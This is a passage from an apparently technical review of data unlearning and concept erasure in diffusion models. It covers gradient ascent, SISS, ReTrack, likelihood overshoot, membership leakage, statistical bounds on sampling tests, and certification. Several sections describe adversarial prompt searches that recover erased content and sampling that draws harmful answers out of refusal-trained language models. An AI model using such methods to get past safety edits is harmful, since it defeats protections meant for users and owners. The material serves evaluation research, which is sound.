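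As the NLL rose from 1.00 to 15.79, it must have come close to 6.17. Alberti and colleagues report only the end of the run, so it is unclear whether the model could still generate digits at that point. Testing copies of the model saved every few steps would answer this. The paper also gives the NLL only for the T-shirt. A ruined model may assign a high NLL to every image, so without the NLL of an ordinary digit under the same model, we cannot tell how much of the rise was specific to the T-shirt.

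### How SISS restrains the ascent

SISS, the paper's own method, combines ordinary training on the retain set with a weighted ascent term and adds safeguards to the ascent. Computing this combination directly takes two passes through the network, one for a noised retained picture and one for a noised forgotten picture. SISS instead uses a single noised picture for both terms, made from the forgotten picture with probability $w$ and from the retained one with probability $1-w$. It then weights the two errors by how likely each source was to produce the noised picture. With $w=0.5$, no weight exceeds 2, which keeps training stable.

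On average over many draws, $w$ should make no difference, but in practice it made a large one. With $w=0$ the method behaved like plain fine-tuning on the digits, and with $w=1$ it behaved like plain ascent. Alberti and colleagues suspect that the gradients vary too much between draws. A lightly noised digit almost never looks like a noised T-shirt, so when $w$ is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is nearly always close to zero.

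The other safeguard is the limit on the ascent gradient, which SISS holds at about a tenth of the size of the other term's gradient by adjusting the weight of the ascent term during training. Alberti and colleagues prove that with step size $\eta$, and with the added gradient at most a fraction $p$ of the retain gradient, the retain loss $f$ satisfies

$$f(\theta')\le f(\theta)-(1-p-\varepsilon)\,\eta\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2$$

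where $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the step size. With $p=0.1$, every small enough step therefore still improves the model on the retain set. The proof assumes exact gradients, though. In a well-trained model the exact retain gradient is close to zero, while the gradient from a small batch of pictures isn't, because the batch is random. A tenth of the batch gradient could well exceed the whole of the exact one. Alberti and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't show that the added term makes the model forget. That evidence comes from the experiment, which the table summarises with averages over five runs.

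| Model | Fine-tuning steps | NLL of the T-shirt | T-shirts among 30,720 images | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.00 | 0.74% | 9.6 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | – | 6.17 | 0% | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned on digits only | 300 | 1.19 | 0.04% | 9.5 |
| SISS, $w=0$ | 300 | 1.04 | 0.003% | 9.4 |
| SISS, $w=0.5$ | 300 | 8.09 | 0% | 9.2 |
| SISS with two separate passes | 300 | 8.68 | 0% | 9.2 |
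| SISS, $w=1$ | 100 | 9.30 | Not reported | 1.2 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 12.04 | Not reported | 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent (NegGrad) | 100 | 15.79 | Not reported | 1.3 |

With $w=0.5$, the T-shirt became very unlikely and the digits stayed almost as good as before. Ascent can therefore lower a likelihood without badly damaging the model, if it is limited and ordinary training runs alongside it. But SISS also made the T-shirt less likely than the retrained model did. The T-shirt's NLL of 8.09 means that the edited model assigns it a slightly lower likelihood than a generator of uniformly random pixels would.

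### Why likelihood and frequency disagree

With $w=0$, the T-shirt became about 250 times rarer, while its NLL rose only from 1.00 to 1.04 bits per dimension. These results are consistent. If a model draws exactly the same T-shirt 250 times less often, the T-shirt's likelihood falls by a factor of 250, which adds about 8 bits to its NLL. Spread over 784 pixels, that is 0.01 bits per dimension, less than the measured rise of 0.04.

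The opposite can happen as well. Suppose a model reproduces a memorised T-shirt with independent errors of about one brightness level per pixel. If training then shifts every pixel of its version by three levels, the NLL of the original picture rises by

$$\frac{3^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 6.5\ \text{bits per dimension}$$

That is more than the difference between the original and the retrained model, and the model would still be drawing the T-shirt. A high NLL shows that the model rarely or never produces this exact picture. Other tests are needed to show whether it produces something that looks the same. For SISS with $w=0.5$, the count of generated T-shirts agrees with the NLL, although a count of zero also has limits as evidence.

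### Forgetting a face

Alberti and colleagues repeated the experiment with six portraits from CelebA-HQ, using each method for 60 steps to delete one portrait at a time from a model that others had trained on the whole dataset. Gradient ascent raised the average NLL of the deleted face from 1.257 to 6.844 and the FID from 30.3 to 334.3, so the model could no longer generate faces. SISS with $w=0.5$ raised the NLL to 1.442 and lowered the FID to 25.1.

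They also added noise to each deleted face up to step 250 of 1,000, used the edited model to remove the noise, and compared the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copies. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.36 with SISS and to 0.02 with plain ascent. Plain fine-tuning on the remaining faces left the score at 0.87 and made the deleted face slightly more likely, with an NLL of 1.240.

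This experiment had no retrained model for comparison, and the T-shirt result is a poor guide to what one would have shown. A model trained only on digits assigns a T-shirt a very low likelihood because it looks nothing like a digit, whereas a portrait looks much like the 29,999 others. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEND*, ran a helpful control on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of reconstruction. Before any unlearning, the pictures to be forgotten had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for 500 test pictures the model had never seen, so by this measure there was almost nothing to forget.

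If the same holds for portraits, a retrained model would give the deleted face an NLL close to the original 1.257. Ascent's 6.844 would then be far too high, and even SISS might raise the NLL too much. SISS's increase of 0.185 bits per dimension adds up to about 36,000 bits over 196,608 dimensions.

### What an overshoot gives away

An overshoot, in which the unlearned model gives a deleted image a lower likelihood than a model retrained without it would, fails the retraining standard. It can also defeat the purpose of data unlearning, because an unusually low likelihood can reveal that the image was in the training data. A person who asks a company to delete a portrait may not want anyone to learn that it was ever in the collection.

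Park and Park (2025), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, checked this with two membership tests, which use the size of the model's errors on a picture to judge whether it was in the training data. In the original model, the errors on unseen pictures were 1.32 times those on training pictures in one test and 1.12 times in the other. After SISS, the errors on the deleted data were 108 and 278 times those on training pictures. A model that had never seen the deleted data should have ratios near 1.32 and 1.12. Anyone with the model and a candidate picture could therefore notice that the errors are far too large for an ordinary unseen picture and infer that someone had deleted it from the model.

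This test did not include plain gradient ascent. That method might hide the deleted picture better, but only because it also makes large errors on everything else.

### Choosing where to apply the ascent

Park and Park argue that much of the damage comes from raising the loss equally at every noise level. In a toy model of points arranged in two half-moons, ascent at low noise levels alone made the samples worse without making the model forget. Ascent at middle levels worked best for removing individual points. For models without captions, they therefore confine ascent to steps 250 to 750 and filter fine detail out of the error so that ascent acts only on coarse structure.

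Limiting deletion to half of the noise levels helped SISS on CelebA-HQ. The deleted faces came out as more natural pictures, with an aesthetic score of 5.5 instead of 4.1 when denoising started from step 250, and the FID barely changed. The ratios in the membership tests fell to about 6 and 53, still well above those of unseen pictures. The change didn't help plain ascent, whose FID rose from 360 to 375. Ascent without a retain term evidently ruins the model even with this limit.

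Panda, M S and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, restrain ascent differently, for cases where the retain set is no longer available. They subtract the forget loss as usual but, like Heng and Soh, add a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. The result depends on the strength of the penalty, and the method makes no reference to the forget loss that a retrained model would reach.

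### Methods that replace ascent

The newest methods for data unlearning don't use gradient ascent. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the forgotten picture and trains the network to denoise it towards the most similar pictures in the retain set, as if the noised picture had come from them. When the forgotten pictures are T-shirts and the retained ones are digits, the network learns to turn noised T-shirts into digits. If computed over the whole retain set, this objective has the same optimum as ordinary training on that set, but it concentrates on the region where the model has to change. In practice, *ReTrack* uses only the ten nearest neighbours.

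Shi and colleagues reran the older methods for comparison. The table gives these methods' average NLL for the forgotten picture, with the FID in brackets.

| Method | MNIST T-shirt | CelebA-HQ | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 (1.2) | 1.29 (18.0) | 3.22 (5.3) |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 1.14 (2.2) | 1.28 (22.2) | 3.22 (8.8) |
| SISS | 4.53 (3.1) | 1.44 (22.0) | 3.21 (9.1) |
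| ReTrack | 8.28 (2.1) | 1.51 (21.3) | 3.44 (8.5) |
| EraseDiff | 8.77 (6.9) | 2.59 (113.2) | 3.55 (29.2) |
| Gradient ascent | 14.84 (276.7) | 6.93 (424.6) | 4.33 (81.0) |

Gradient ascent again raised the NLL the most and did by far the most damage on all three datasets. The result for SISS on the T-shirt is informative in another way. These runs lasted 50 steps and ended at 4.53, below the retrained model's 6.17, whereas the 300-step runs of Alberti and colleagues ended above it. SISS apparently passes the right level without stopping there, just as one would expect of a method that contains an ascent term. (The comparison is rough, since the two groups measured 1.00 and 0.81 for the original model.)

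ReTrack also seems to overshoot, at 8.28, although its objective points towards the retrained solution. A likely reason is that a real retrained network never reaches the exact optimum of its loss, which would reproduce only the training pictures and give anything else almost no likelihood. A real network generalises, so it gives some likelihood to pictures it hasn't seen. ReTrack trains intensively on the region around the T-shirt, so it can push the likelihood there below the retrained model's.

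Shi and colleagues nevertheless count a higher NLL as better forgetting, and so do Leghettas and Püschel. Leghettas and Püschel's method, BEND, directs the model towards the average of several retained pictures instead of the nearest ones, and searches for a loss that suits the task. On CelebA-HQ it reached an NLL of 2.09, against 1.52 for ReTrack, with a slightly better FID. The higher NLL is an improvement only if it is closer to what a retrained model would score, and the CIFAR-10 control suggests that ReTrack's smaller change may be closer. Leghettas and Püschel make a similar point about similarity scores on CIFAR-10, where both methods push the scores of forgotten pictures far below those of unseen ones.

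They also tried plain ascent on Stable Diffusion for 48 training pictures that the model had memorised, using 30 steps and a separate model for each picture. The average similarity between the generated and memorised pictures fell from 0.770 to 0.015. Unrelated pictures score about 0.1, so ascent overshot again. Here the damage was concentrated on what the model was supposed to forget. An automatic quality score fell from 0.79 to 0.32 for prompts that used to bring up the memorised pictures, but only from 0.90 to 0.84 for unrelated prompts. BEND reduced the similarity to 0.084 for all 48 pictures in a single model and kept the quality score at 0.81.

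Some of the memorised pictures could still be recovered despite the low similarity. When Leghettas and Püschel fine-tuned the BEND models for 100 steps on the retained pictures for the same prompts, the similarity roughly doubled, and in one run the model again produced near-copies of 8 of the 48 pictures. Some of the retained pictures were themselves very close to the memorised ones, which must have helped.

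### From one picture to all churches

All three groups that measured NLL on smaller models evaluated Stable Diffusion only by similarity, quality or counts of copies. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, so the formula gives the likelihood of a 16,384-dimensional compressed code, not of the picture itself. Rusanovsky's search showed that several codes can decode to nearly the same picture, so an edited model might assign one code a very low likelihood and still generate the picture from another.

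The likelihood also depends on the caption. An image of a church can become unlikely given the caption "a photo of a church" but stay as likely as before with an empty caption. Measuring the likelihood with both captions can therefore help distinguish the two accounts of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance should raise the NLL of church images only when the caption names churches, while destruction-based removal should raise it with an empty caption too. Lu and colleagues inferred from their probes that the unconditional likelihood was lower, but computing it for their gradient-ascent models would test this much more directly.

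The harder problem is measuring a whole concept rather than a single picture. To learn whether a model has lost churches, we would like to know the total probability of all pictures that show one, and the average NLL of a sample of church pictures is a poor substitute. If an edit made every church picture a thousand times less likely and changed nothing else about them, the NLL of each would rise by only 0.0006 bits per dimension. If it instead raised the NLL of one picture out of 500 by 5 bits per dimension and left the others alone, the average would rise by 0.01, about 16 times as much. One of Khalafi and colleagues' objectives uses this kind of average, approximated by the ELBO, so it has the same weakness. The spread of NLL values across many church pictures, including some outside the forget set, would be more informative than their mean.

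Any such measurement would also need two comparisons. The first is with unrelated pictures, such as golf balls, under the same edited model, because a general rise in NLL would point to damage. The second is with a model that never saw a church. Nobody has such a version of Stable Diffusion, but training a model without one class is practical on CIFAR-10, and Heng and Soh have already trained one on nine of the ten classes. One could run gradient ascent on the airplanes and compare their NLL at each step with their NLL under the nine-class model. This would show whether ascent ever reaches the right level for a whole concept while the other classes are still intact.

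## Why sampling the finished model is a weak test

A likelihood measurement covers one picture at a time, but a model's owner usually wants to know how often the model draws any church. The direct way to find out is to generate images from the finished model and count the churches, and most papers on concept erasure rely on this post-hoc sampling. It needs no access to the weights, takes little compute, and measures what users will see. It is also good at exposing failures. If an edited model still draws churches 5% of the time, a batch of 100 images has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. A batch with no churches is much harder to interpret.

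### What a count of zero allows

Suppose the model draws the concept in a fraction $p$ of its images. The chance that none of $n$ independent images shows it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean batch would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the general form of this bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also applies when the concept appears in a few of the images. If it appears in one of 100 images, for example, the bound rises from 3.0% to 4.7%.

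Published tests vary widely in size. When Alberti and colleagues removed memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion, they counted a run as successful if none of 16 images generated at the end was memorised and image quality had held up throughout. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses 100 images per erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, uses 150, from five prompt templates with 30 random seeds each. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) uses 200. At the other extreme, Alberti and colleagues generated 30,720 images to look for the T-shirt among the digits.

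The unedited model in that experiment drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its images. For each batch size, the table gives the bound, the chance that this model would produce a clean batch, and the number of unwanted images per million that the bound allows.

| Images, none showing the concept | 95% upper bound | Chance that a 0.74% rate goes unnoticed | Allowed per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 89% | 171,000 |
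| 100 | 3.0% | 48% | 29,500 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 33% | 19,800 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 23% | 14,900 |
| 30,720 | 0.01% | Practically none | 98 |

A model that had unlearned nothing would therefore pass a 16-image test for the T-shirt 89% of the time. Alberti and colleagues used a larger test for the T-shirt and kept the 16-image test for prompts that often produced a memorised picture, where passing is stronger evidence. If a prompt produces the picture in a third of its images, a batch of 16 will miss it by chance only about once in 650 tries. A batch without the picture therefore shows that the rate has fallen, but the new rate could still be as high as 17%.

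Small rates matter because popular services generate many outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and receives a million queries a day. It will produce one such answer a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. An image service with the same traffic and the T-shirt model's original rate would produce 7,400 T-shirts a day. Even if a test of 30,720 images found no T-shirts, the resulting bound would allow up to 98 a day. For a text-to-image model, these totals apply only to requests like those in the test, such as requests for a church, which most users never make.

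The bound also holds only if nobody used the test to decide when to stop training. Suppose an engineer checks 16 fresh images at ten points during gradient ascent and stops at the first clean batch. If the true rate stayed at 17% throughout, each batch would have a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean batch in ten would be 40%. The final count has to come from new images generated after all training choices are fixed.

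### What the bound leaves out

The rate $p$ depends on the prompts, sampler and guidance scale. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* generates all its images with a deterministic sampler, 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. Finding no images of the erased concept under those settings doesn't limit how high the rate could be under others. When Lu and colleagues switched to a random sampler, ESD-u models generated the erased object 13 times as often.

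Pooling prompts hides differences in how often each one produces the concept. The 200 images in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure* come from ten prompts, or 20 images each if they are evenly divided. If none of the 200 shows the concept, the average rate is at most 1.5%, but the rate for any single prompt could still be as high as 14%. In language models, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without trying to trick the model could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for fixed inputs.

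A classifier usually decides which images show the concept, and it can miss some. If it recognises a fraction $s$ of the churches, a clean batch limits only $p\times s$, so we have to divide the bound on $p$ by $s$. With a classifier that finds 80% of churches, 100 clean images allow a rate of up to 3.7% instead of 3.0%. But $s$ is hard to know for an edited model. Researchers can measure it on photographs or on the original model's images, but the edited model may draw crooked, half-finished churches that a person would recognise and the classifier would not. Lu and colleagues also looked only at the classifier's top label, so they might have missed a church behind a row of parked cars.

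If a model generates a church in 0.01% of images, a batch of 30,720 should contain about three. A detector that wrongly reports a church in 1% of images will also flag about 300 images that don't contain one. People can look through the flagged images, but searching the other 30,000 for churches the detector missed is much more work.

A badly damaged model can get an excellent score on this test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that one method, SAeUron, erased the target concepts from 100% of images, but the average CLIP score, used there to measure general image generation, fell from 25.75 to 14.07. A competing method kept the CLIP score at 24.57 and erased the concepts from 96.8% of images, so it ranks below SAeUron if only erasure is counted.

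Good images of something else do not show that the concept has been removed either. A model that produces a good image of a barn for the prompt "church" may still be able to generate churches, as textual inversion showed for UCE.

### Searching harder

One alternative is to search for the prompts most likely to bring the concept back and report how often the search succeeds. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) show that the result depends heavily on how many queries the search uses. They applied three methods meant to stop SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, from producing sexual content. They then ran three existing prompt-search attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using five random seeds for each.

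| Erasure method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Highest seed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE (steers the sampler without retraining) | 0% | 60% | 80% |

With 100 queries, all three methods looked perfect. The search's success was still rising at 10,000 queries, and the differences between seeds grew with the number of queries. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the result of a search with a fixed number of queries doesn't support a claim about what a longer search would find.

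Part of this rise may come simply from making more queries. If an attack counts as successful once any query works, and each query has a fixed chance of about 1 in 10,000 of working, the success rate will be 1% after 100 queries, 10% after 1,000 and 65% after 10,000. The first and last figures are almost exactly those for UCE. Running 10,000 queries with ordinary prompts would show how much the search contributed.

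### A certificate and its assumptions

Mansi and colleagues propose replacing the attack rate with an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence. They work with text embeddings instead of written prompts. For each concept, they train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of prompts about the concept from those of neutral prompts. The classifier's weights give a direction along which an embedding becomes more or less like the concept. They then shift the embedding of each of 600 prompts along this direction by many random distances, close to the point where a second classifier no longer detects the concept.

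If the second classifier still finds the concept in a shifted embedding, the edited model generates an image from it with fresh noise, and a third classifier checks the image. If it does not, the shifted embedding is no use as a test, and the method cautiously counts it as though the concept had appeared. The bound adds up everything that could have gone wrong:

$$B=\hat p_{\text{shift}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_{\text{text}}+\hat e_{\text{image}}+\text{margins}$$

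Here $\hat p_{\text{shift}}$ is the share of useless shifts, $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of generated images in which the classifier detects the concept, and the two $\hat e$ terms are the measured error rates of the text and image classifiers. The margins allow for sampling error in these four measurements. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true average exceeds the measured average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The chosen margins total 4 percentage points and require 138,156 trials for each text measurement and 12,270 images for each image measurement.

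As an example, they apply the procedure to an unedited model, SDXL-Turbo, and the concept of violence:

$$26.8\%+15.8\%+13.4\%+13.7\%+4.0\%=73.7\%$$

Only 15.8 points of this total come from images in which the classifier detected the concept. The same measurements would give a bound of 57.9% for a model that never produced violent images. A high bound can therefore result from poor classifiers and useless shifts as much as from leakage.

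The main experiment tests six erasure methods on two models, covering ten artistic styles, three kinds of unsafe content and ten celebrities. Mansi and colleagues report that the certified bounds exceed attack success rates by 16.2% on average, which their detailed results suggest means percentage points above the average attack. The gap is about 11 points when measured from the strongest attack in each case. For celebrities erased from SD-Turbo by SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the concept, the bound was 65.2% and the best attack reached 13.3%. This difference is not necessarily hidden leakage, since an upper bound is supposed to lie above the true rate.

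The bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, method and category. In the other four, an attack exceeded the bound. For example, when MACE had erased artistic styles from SD-Turbo, one attack succeeded with 50.2% of its prompts, compared with a bound of 42.7%. Mansi and colleagues explain that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish and lay outside the region the certificate covers.

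That region is narrow, consisting of shifts in a single direction around 600 prompts. The 138,156 text trials are about 230 variations on each prompt. Hoeffding's inequality allows this, but the guarantee covers only those 600 prompts. It also bounds only the average rate over the random shifts, so a few embeddings in the region could still produce the concept every time. And it holds only if the classifiers make no more mistakes on the edited model's images than on the images used to measure their errors.

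Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. For SD-Turbo, the paper gives accuracies of 94.2% for the text classifier and 93.1% for the image classifier. The classifiers' error rates and the margins alone add up to 16.7%, but the average bound for UCE on artistic styles is 5.1%. Either the classifiers were far more accurate on those styles, or the reported bounds leave something out.

None of the six certified methods raises the diffusion loss on a forget set. The closest is CoGFD, which Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* to remove combinations such as children drinking wine while keeping children and wine. Its loss includes a term labelled "gradient ascent":

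$$\alpha\,e^{-D(\theta,\tilde\theta,m)}$$

$D$ measures how far the edited network's noise predictions for the combination $m$ have moved from those of a frozen copy $\tilde\theta$ during the early denoising steps. Training increases this distance, so it moves the network away from its old predictions rather than from the noise in particular images. The exponential can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the distance grows, whereas the gradient in plain gradient ascent gets larger. The certificate for CoGFD is therefore not evidence about gradient ascent. Running the procedure on a gradient-ascent model would take fairly little compute, about 25 minutes per concept on one graphics card, but the image classifier would first have to be tested on that model's damaged pictures.

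### Measuring a rate that is too small to count

Counting gets expensive when the rate is low. The relative error of a count is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes a million images. Importance sampling reduces the cost. It draws from an altered model $q$ that produces the rare output more often, and corrects for the alteration by weighting each output:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[h(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

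where $h(x)$ is 1 if the output shows the concept and 0 otherwise. An output that the altered model produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth.

Angell and colleagues apply this to language models, where the probabilities in the fraction are easy to compute. They make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, and can then estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. In their brute-force comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with 1.6% of 313 such requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74.0% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to the inputs instead, for outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample of the size allowed. *Forecasting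 Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the much larger number expected in use, which works only if the test queries resemble the later ones.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to diffusion models in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method, DireSMC, denoises many images at once and pushes each one slightly towards the rare event at every step. An ordinary step samples from a Gaussian, and the push moves its centre without changing its width. This makes it easy to compute the ratio of the step's probability under the ordinary sampler to its probability under the pushed one. The method accumulates these ratios into a weight for each image, and from time to time it copies images with large weights and drops those with small ones. The weighted share of images that end up in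 the event is an unbiased estimate of how often the ordinary sampler would produce it.

They tested the method on a mixture of Gaussians and on a climate model, where the event was an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. For an event with a probability of about 3 in 1,000, the method needed 9 times less computation than counting occurrences in ordinary samples. For one with a probability of 1.4 in 100,000, it needed 1,413 times less, and its average estimate was within about 4% of the value from some ten million ordinary samples.

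Nobody seems to have tried this on an erased concept, although Lu and colleagues' probe already uses an outside classifier to push samples toward the concept. Adding the weights to those runs would give an estimate of how often the concept appears without the push. An image could count as a church if a classifier's church score is above some threshold, but the classifier's mistakes would then affect the estimate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, most of the images counted might be ones the classifier wrongly scores as churches.

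Even with a poor push, the estimate stays correct on average, but if the push misses the route by which the model usually reaches a church, nearly every run will give a rate that is too low, which will look like successful erasure. DireSMC also has an optional step that keeps the copied images from becoming too alike. This step requires the network's predictions to be the gradient of a density, and gradient ascent may have destroyed that property. The basic weighting doesn't need it.

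### Why the right answer isn't zero

Even a perfect measurement would not give a rate of exactly zero. The random sampler adds Gaussian noise after every step but the last, and a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. Just before the last step, therefore, every region of possible images has a positive probability, whatever the network has predicted. The last step adds no noise, but every region still has a positive probability after it if the network's output is continuous and bounded, so any model will eventually generate a church if it is sampled without limit.

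The chance that random noise leads the model to draw a church can be extremely small. Suppose the compressed code of a church differs from what the network was about to draw by one standard deviation of the added noise in each of 16,384 dimensions. The chance that a single draw of noise moves the image even halfway to the church is about $10^{-892}$. That is negligible in practice, but it is not zero, so "the model never draws churches" is false of every model, and a useful claim has to state a rate.

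A tester can set a threshold for how often the concept may appear. If one church in 10,000 images is acceptable, the tester needs about 30,000 images, none showing a church, to show that the model meets this standard for the tested prompts. The threshold depends on how much harm an unwanted image would do, so it will differ between a trademarked character and a private photograph.

The retraining standard instead requires a comparison with a retrained model, because a model that never saw the forget set may still produce some of it by guessing. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this for language models by asking questions about invented authors and counting how often at least one of $k$ randomly sampled answers was right. The table gives the results for a model trained on the authors, one retrained without the authors to be forgotten, and three unlearned models. GradDiff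 is gradient ascent with a retain term. BLUR-NPO builds on a bounded version of ascent, and RULE-GradDiff repeats GradDiff on the correct answers that still come up in sampling.

| Model | One answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

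The retrained model got 62.2% of the questions right at least once in 128 tries without ever having read about the authors, so it would badly fail a test that required it never to answer correctly. GradDiff stays close to the original model, so it has forgotten little. RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues present as the best method, scores far below the retrained model, so it avoids the right answers more than ignorance would explain. SISS and plain ascent similarly made the T-shirt less likely than retraining did.

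Comparing the edited model with one trained without churches would also change how to interpret a batch of images with no churches. Suppose that the model trained without them, when prompted for a church, combined towers and arched windows into a passable one 2% of the time. If the edited model produced no churches in 500 images, its rate would be below 0.6%. That would satisfy an owner who wants churches gone, but the edited model would draw fewer churches than the model trained without them.

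## Telling removal from damage, and verifying a claim of forgetting

When a probe of an edited model produces no churches in 500 images, the concept may be gone, or the model may still contain it but be too damaged to draw it. This ambiguity is most serious for gradient ascent, which resisted most probes better than other methods but also harmed other concepts the most. A few control experiments can separate the two explanations, and most of these experiments use models that already exist or that a small laboratory could train.

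### Probing for something that should still be there

The easiest control is to run the same probe on the same model for a concept that nobody tried to erase. If textual inversion can't find an embedding for churches in a model trained to forget them, it should still find one for parachutes. If it finds neither, the network has probably stopped responding properly to any embedding, and the failure to find churches is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten them.

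A ratio makes the comparison easier to read. Let $a$ be the rate at which the edited model produces a concept under some probe, and $b$ the rate for the original model:

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{church}}/b_{\text{church}}}{a_{\text{parachute}}/b_{\text{parachute}}}$$

$R$ is about 1 if ascent damaged everything equally, and close to 0 if the loss is specific to churches. For gradient ascent with plain prompts, Lu and colleagues report averages of 0.6% for erased objects and 52.2% for others, which gives an $R$ of about 0.01 if the original model draws both equally well. But they tested unrelated concepts only with plain prompts, and a low $R$ there doesn't guarantee a low $R$ under a probe. Textual inversion, for example, searches by sending gradients back through the whole network thousands of times, and a network might be too distorted for that search to work even if it still responds to familiar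 words.

### Damaging a model on purpose

A stricter control is a second model that has been damaged just as badly by ascent on a different concept. For example, ascent on golf balls could continue until the model's accuracy on a third group of objects, such as parachutes and French horns, matched that of the church model. Both models would then be probed for churches. If the golf-ball model can still finish a partly generated church and the church model can't, general damage can't explain the church model's failure.

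Lu and colleagues' public models allow a rough version of this test. Their golf-ball, parachute and chainsaw models all went through gradient ascent, but none was trained to forget churches.

However, two models can have the same average damage but differ in what was damaged. Ascent on churches is likely to disturb stone walls, towers and arched windows more than ascent on golf balls does. A third model, trained to forget castles, would help test for this. If ascent on castles blocks churches as thoroughly as ascent on churches does, the damage affects old stone buildings in general.

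### A model that never saw a painting

Neither control shows how a model without the concept would behave, because finding that out requires training one. Heng and Soh did this for one class of CIFAR-10, and Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, did it for art as a whole. They trained a text-to-image model with the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 9.11 million captioned photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained artwork. They also trained the image decoder from scratch and replaced CLIP, the usual text encoder, with one trained only on text. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

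One of the researchers checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found 71 with some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures and logos, but no paintings. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound when a sample contains no cases, the whole collection could still contain up to about 2,700 paintings. The model is therefore close to one that never saw a painting, but it may have seen some.

Ren and colleagues then tried to teach the network the styles of 17 artists. For each artist, they trained a small add-on for 1,000 steps on between 9 and 50 paintings. On CSD, a measure of how similar two pictures are in style, the add-ons' pictures scored 0.34, while those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, scored 0.22. In a survey, people preferred the add-ons' imitations in 76.2% of comparisons.

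Relearning alone doesn't show that an edited model kept a concept. If Van Gogh's style returns after someone fine-tunes the model on a few dozen of his paintings, the model may not have kept any of it, because a model with almost no experience of art can learn a style from as few examples. Ren and colleagues traced which training pictures had most influenced such a model's images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, and ordinary photographs ranked highest. The model apparently built the styles partly from what it had learned from photographs.

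StyleAligned and StyleID, which copy a style from a reference picture without training or changing the weights, gave the opposite result. The table compares their average CSD scores for five artists with those of the add-on.

| Method | Model trained without art | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on trained on paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 0.11 | 0.29 |

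Textual inversion on Van Gogh's paintings also failed to find an embedding that reproduced his style in the model trained without art, though it found one for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ren and colleagues treat this as confirmation that their model has no knowledge of art. They show example pictures rather than a success rate, and their model differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its text encoder as well as its training data. Still, the result suggests that textual inversion can distinguish models with knowledge of a style from models without it. On this probe, gradient-ascent models behave more like the model that never learned the concept than like UCE or ESD-x models. This is evidence for removal, provided that the controls rule out damage.

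This model lacks all art, not just one painter's work, which makes the comparison less direct. A model trained on every painter except Van Gogh would have learned thick brushstrokes and swirling skies from other pictures, and textual inversion might well combine them into his style.

### How fast is too fast?

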